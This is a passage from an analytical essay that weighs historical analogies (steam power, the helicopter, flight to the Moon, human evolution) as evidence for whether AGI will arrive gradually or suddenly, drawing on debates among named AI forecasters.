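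A 5% chance that AGI will have a sudden large effect means odds of 1 to 19. Suppose we learn something about AI that is four times as likely if AGI will have such an effect as if it won't. The odds become 4 to 19, a chance of about 17%. To reach 50%, we would need evidence that is 19 times as likely if it will as if it won't.

Shah agreed that "totally new physics" would be good evidence of that kind, but he didn't see anything similar in AI. He thought the brain might be the same sort of thing as the neural networks of the day, and that reaching human level might be no more special than building the first bridge longer than 10 metres. Bensinger answered that he was pointing to humans, who can do biochemistry and particle physics although their ancestors never needed either, and was not predicting anything mysterious.

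Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, saw a problem with giving up base rates. If a poor record is no reason to doubt that AGI will have sudden effects, it is hard to see why it should be a reason to doubt the many start-ups with a plausible technical story about how they will transform an industry. He thought none of the investor Peter Thiel's many ambitious bets on physical technology had come close to its original vision.

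Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, separated three things people might learn from past inventions: whether AI works in a similar way, how often researchers make great leaps of insight, and how people misjudge new technology. He found Bensinger's argument fairly convincing on the first. But if great leaps are rare, AGI is more likely to come by a route that doesn't need one. And if people usually exaggerate how different a new technology is, they may be exaggerating how different AI is.

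Bensinger replied that the rarity of great leaps is no evidence of how big a nuclear explosion will be. He also thought people in 1800 would have done better to work on the physics than to guess which way they were biased.

He is right about the size of the explosion, but forecasters also want to know how inventors will reach AGI, and past inventions are better evidence about that than about AGI's effects. What AGI could do depends on what minds can do, and steam engines are no guide to that. How many breakthroughs it needs, and how long each takes, depends partly on how people do research. Like Watt and Sikorsky, AI researchers still copy one another, try things without a full theory, and discover some problems only after solving others.

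The mathematics of 2026 is a small example of this. AI solved hundreds of open problems, which had large effects on mathematicians but only slight practical effects. Anyone who knew what mathematicians do and how slowly people find uses for theorems could have predicted that without studying steam engines.

### Four common faults

**Choosing cases to suit the conclusion.** Yudkowsky complains that people play "reference class tennis", picking whichever past cases give the answer they want. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he also explains when base rates work. Japanese students in one study expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When researchers asked about earlier essays, the students said they had usually finished those one day before, too. The old essays were as similar to the new one as they were to each other, so they were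 a good guide to when the students would finish it. Yudkowsky doesn't think farming, industry and self-improving AI are similar in this way.

Steam engines, penicillin and suspension bridges are very unlike each other, so AI doesn't fail this sensible test just by being unlike a steam engine. It fails only if it differs from all three in some way that matters more than their differences from one another. Its ability to do research may be such a difference.

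Hanson replied to Yudkowsky in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that every comparison leaves out some details, and that the right ones to leave out depend on the purpose. A hammer and a mask may have similar colours and textures, which matters to someone choosing a wall decoration but not to someone carrying them around. Hanson thinks research on innovation and economic growth has found the features that matter for machine minds. Yudkowsky disagrees, and this example doesn't settle which of them is right. But it lets them argue about which features matter, which is a more specific question than whether a likeness is deep.

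Yudkowsky has faced the same complaint. In 2021 he said, from his memory of a conversation, that Steve Jobs could not find a successor 90% as good as himself, even with all of Apple's money. He argued that the leading AI project might have no close rivals either. Christiano said he expected progress in a technology to resemble past technological progress, and that this implied nothing about Jobs. Yudkowsky suspected him of deciding which cases counted after seeing how they turned out. Shulman suggested using measured distributions instead. Jobs was an extreme case among a great many chief executives, so he would have few equals, while data on new technologies suggest that leaders are usually months or a few years ahead.

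The steam engine and the helicopter both eventually worked, so looking only at successes like these can't show how likely a technology is to work. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls other technologies that people expected to change everything, including expert systems, molecular machines and the Hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through tubes at high speed. The companies formed to build the Hyperloop have all shut down.

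This fault matters more for some questions than for others. Someone asking whether AGI will ever arrive needs to count the failures, but it is reasonable to study only technologies that did arrive when asking whether AGI would come gradually or suddenly. Brooks himself uses only successes, including sailing ships, domestic electricity and shipping containers, when he says that technologies take more than 50 years to reshape an economy. That is fine for measuring how long success takes, but he may have unintentionally chosen slow examples.

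Yudkowsky points out that whatever happens with AI, people will find a precedent for it afterwards. If one AI suddenly outgrows everything else, they will say it was like the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say it was like the invention of farming. If nothing happens, they will compare it to failed prophecies of the end of the world.

The remedy is to write predictions down in advance. Brooks published a long list with dates on 1 January 2018 and promised to grade it every year until 2050. He predicted that people would agree on the "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027, and that its key paper already existed. Large language models became the next big thing in 2023, and the transformer paper had appeared in June 2017. In his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he says he was lucky with the date and had no idea that it would be language models. Knowing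 how fast research usually moves helped him predict the timing but not what the invention would be, which is about what one should expect from such knowledge.

Almost any change looks gradual if you choose the right measure. Even if an AI redesigned itself 1,000 times in a day and ended up far beyond human ability, a later economist could plot the 1,000 versions and call the progress steady. A theory of gradual progress that fits this case as well as it fits the steam engine doesn't predict anything.

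But people can choose a measure before they know the result, and pick one that someone was already trying to improve. AI Impacts tried to use measures that people would naturally care about, and still found ten jumps each equal to more than a century of progress. So the claim that progress is usually smooth can fail, and sometimes does. It becomes untestable only if its defenders can change the measure whenever it fails.

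### Surface likeness and human evolution

In *Failure By Analogy* (2008), Yudkowsky objects to this whole way of reasoning. He suggests asking how shocked we could fairly be if an argument's conclusion turned out to be false. We could be very shocked if Mercury turned up in Mars's orbit tomorrow, after centuries of accurate predictions, but not if house prices fell after rising for 20 years. Inventors who built flapping wings because birds have them were relying on the weaker kind of argument. The Wright brothers looked at birds too, but Yudkowsky is fairly confident that their final calculations didn't mention birds.

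His main target was AI researchers who expected neural networks to think because brains are also networks. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008), he called this "science by voodoo doll" and said they might as well build a computer in the shape of a little person and hope it would get up and walk. A later reader rightly commented that the passage had aged poorly. Neural networks have since helped to prove mathematical theorems, though they are far less similar to a human brain than one human brain is to another.

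The argument Yudkowsky attacked was still a bad one. Networks became capable through better training methods, faster chips and more data, and looking like a brain would not have been enough. But he drew too strong a conclusion, since refuting an argument for expecting success gives no reason to expect failure. He also thought that nobody would succeed in designing AI unless they could explain, without referring to brains, how the design would produce intelligence. Developers got a long way without such an explanation, much as the Cornish engineers improved steam engines without a theory of heat. The resemblance to the brain was useful, like Franklin's list, as a suggestion of what to test.

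Critics also object that Yudkowsky relies on an analogy himself. He said in 2021 that natural selection, humans and AGI form "an obvious set", though he admitted that they are too few and too different to give a proper base rate. Christiano asked why *Homo erectus* and present-day AI weren't in the set as well.

By Hesse's standard, evolution is a better analogy than the steam engine in one respect, because it involves intelligence, which is what people want to predict. Its weakness is that people disagree about why humans became so powerful. Jaan Tallinn, who helped to create Skype and now funds AI safety research, summed up two explanations. Either evolution stumbled on a core of general reasoning, or human brains merely became good enough for people to build up knowledge over generations, which eventually led to spaceships. The first explanation suggests that AI could change suddenly once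 it has the same core. If the second is right, AI that can already read most of what people have written may have passed the equivalent point without a sudden takeoff. Human evolution proves that general intelligence is possible and can change the world, but we can't infer from it how many breakthroughs engineers need to build it.

### Brooks and the Moon

Brooks (2020), in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, compares AI with aviation. In the decades after 1956, he says, AI researchers had the equivalent of balloons, kites and gliders. Around 2010, deep learning gave them the equivalent of a light engine, and powered flight began. He expects this kind of AI to transform the world, as aeroplanes did. But he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no amount of work on aeroplanes will achieve because it takes rockets, which work on different principles.

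He adds that nobody knows how hard human-level AI is to build. If the Earth had twice the diameter and the same density, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and chemical rockets probably could not reach orbit. Human-level AI could likewise be much harder than anyone thinks.

Brooks admits that he held the belief first and then looked for an analogy to fit it, so aviation was not his evidence, though the analogy could still be right. Others have drawn quite different conclusions from the same history. Kokotajlo thought AGI might follow fairly soon after computers became powerful enough, as aeroplanes followed light engines. Christiano thinks AI has already had its equivalent of the first flight, while Yudkowsky thinks it hasn't. They all accept the facts about aviation, so their disagreement must be about AI.

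The analogy also lacks the connection that Hesse and Bartha require. An aeroplane can't reach the Moon because its wings and engines need air. For the comparison to work, neural networks would have to depend on something that runs out before they reach human level, and Brooks doesn't say what that is. The timing is also a problem. The first Moon landing came 66 years after the Wrights' first flight. Counting 66 years from 2010 gives 2076, which was 56 years away when Brooks wrote, yet he was uneasy about forecasts of even seven decades.

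A reader of the essay also noticed that there is nothing useful between the atmosphere and the Moon, while there may be many useful systems between present AI and human-level AI. The reader preferred to compare AI with making organic molecules, which people once thought required a vital force. Chemists gradually learned to make more complex ones.

Brooks's doubts about robots have held up better than his doubts about reasoning. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, he says he has seen no laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around an ordinary cluttered home. He still expects no robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048. These forecasts rest on his experience of building robots, including at a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, so they don't depend on what he says about the Moon.

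### Testing the argument from steam

The argument from steam is that AGI, like steam power, will come through a series of useful improvements, spread slowly and give people time to adapt. For this to follow, several things must also be true of AI.

| Premise | For AI | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI needs several more breakthroughs | Doubtful | Researchers' estimates range from almost none to many |
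| Systems without them are useful enough to sell | Supported | Companies already sell them |
| Each new advance will be useful when it comes | Doubtful | This has been true since 2012, but the remaining advances may be different |
| Rivals can copy each advance | Doubtful | Google published the transformer, but companies can keep later ideas secret |
| Each improvement takes years to reach users | False | A developer can give all its users a new model at once |
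| Users take decades to change how they work | Doubtful | Many will be slow, but AI can do some of the work of changing |
| People must find every improvement themselves | False | AI already does part of AI research |

The two false premises weaken the comparison most. Every mine that wanted a better steam engine had to buy one or rebuild its old one. By contrast, copying a trained AI model costs almost nothing, although running the copies requires chips.

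Brooks accepts that copying software is nearly free but says that software still usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely. His example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began in 1969. Commercial versions were on sale 15 years later, and Linux, a free system modelled on it, appeared in 1991. Microsoft didn't adopt Linux until 2012. This is good evidence that software can spread slowly even when copying it is nearly free, but a company that changes its operating system may have to replace many of the programs that run on it. Replacing one AI model with a better one from the same developer is often much easier.

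A reader suggested that such delays were getting shorter, and that adoption might now take 10 years instead of 20 to 50. Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake. People do often make that mistake, and the reader's figure was only a rough guess. But anyone who argues from past cases has to check whether a known difference breaks the comparison, and Brooks's reply gives no reason to think the comparison still holds if delays are getting shorter.

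The more serious difference is that AI agents already do some of the research that improves AI. Steam engines helped engineers build more engines by pumping water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and later by driving the machine tools that made engine parts, but people had to come up with design improvements such as the separate condenser.

Suppose AGI needs five breakthroughs in sequence and the first takes ten years on average. If the rate never changes, all five take an average of 50 years. If each breakthrough makes AI good enough to find the next one twice as fast, the average waits are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 years, or just over 19 in total. Needing ten breakthroughs instead of five would then add only about seven months, so the number of breakthroughs would hardly matter. If each one speeds up research by only 10%, five breakthroughs would still take about 42 years. Nobody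 knows how large the speedup would be. A shortage of chips for experiments could keep it small, and later breakthroughs may be harder to find.

Without its false premises, the argument from steam still gives some reason to expect useful systems at each stage on the way to AGI, but no reason to expect the stages to be decades apart.

### Testing the argument from the helicopter

The helicopter supports the opposite forecast. People pictured flying machines centuries before they could build one. Several parts were missing, and the machine was nearly useless without all of them. If AGI is similar, it could be very far away, and we might see little progress until shortly before it arrives.

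| Premise | For AI | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI needs several parts that don't exist yet | Doubtful | Nobody has a reliable list of missing parts |
| A known limit rules out present designs | Doubtful | Critics have suggested limits, but nobody can calculate one |
| An incomplete system is almost useless | False | Incomplete systems already do valuable work |
| Nothing else can do a missing part's job | Doubtful | People and other software often fill the gaps |
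| The missing parts must come from other industries | Doubtful | Chips for video games helped at first, but AI companies now pay for their own chips and data |
| An incomplete system can't help to find the missing parts | False | AI already does part of AI research |

Engineers can calculate how much power a rotor needs, so we can be sure that Leonardo's machine would have failed. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a language model. People who say that present designs will never reach human level may be right, but they are relying on what current models do badly, and several such weaknesses have already disappeared.

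The premise about incomplete systems is false for AI in general, but it could still be true for a narrower goal, such as AI that does all its own research without human help. A system that does 95% of the work might stop without people to do the rest, while one that does all of it could keep going. So independent research by AI could be all-or-nothing even if progress in AI products is cumulative.

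A later stage in the helicopter's history resembles AI more closely than Leonardo's drawing does. Sales of the autogiro, which couldn't hover, helped Cierva develop the hinged rotor that Focke then used in a helicopter. AI companies likewise earn money from systems that still need people, and spend some of it looking for ways to remove that need. The comparison meets Bartha's first condition because selling the incomplete machine is clearly linked to developing the missing parts. The 13 years between Cierva's first working hinges and the flight of Focke's helicopter are a poor guide to AI, because an autogiro, unlike an AI system, couldn't help design its successor.
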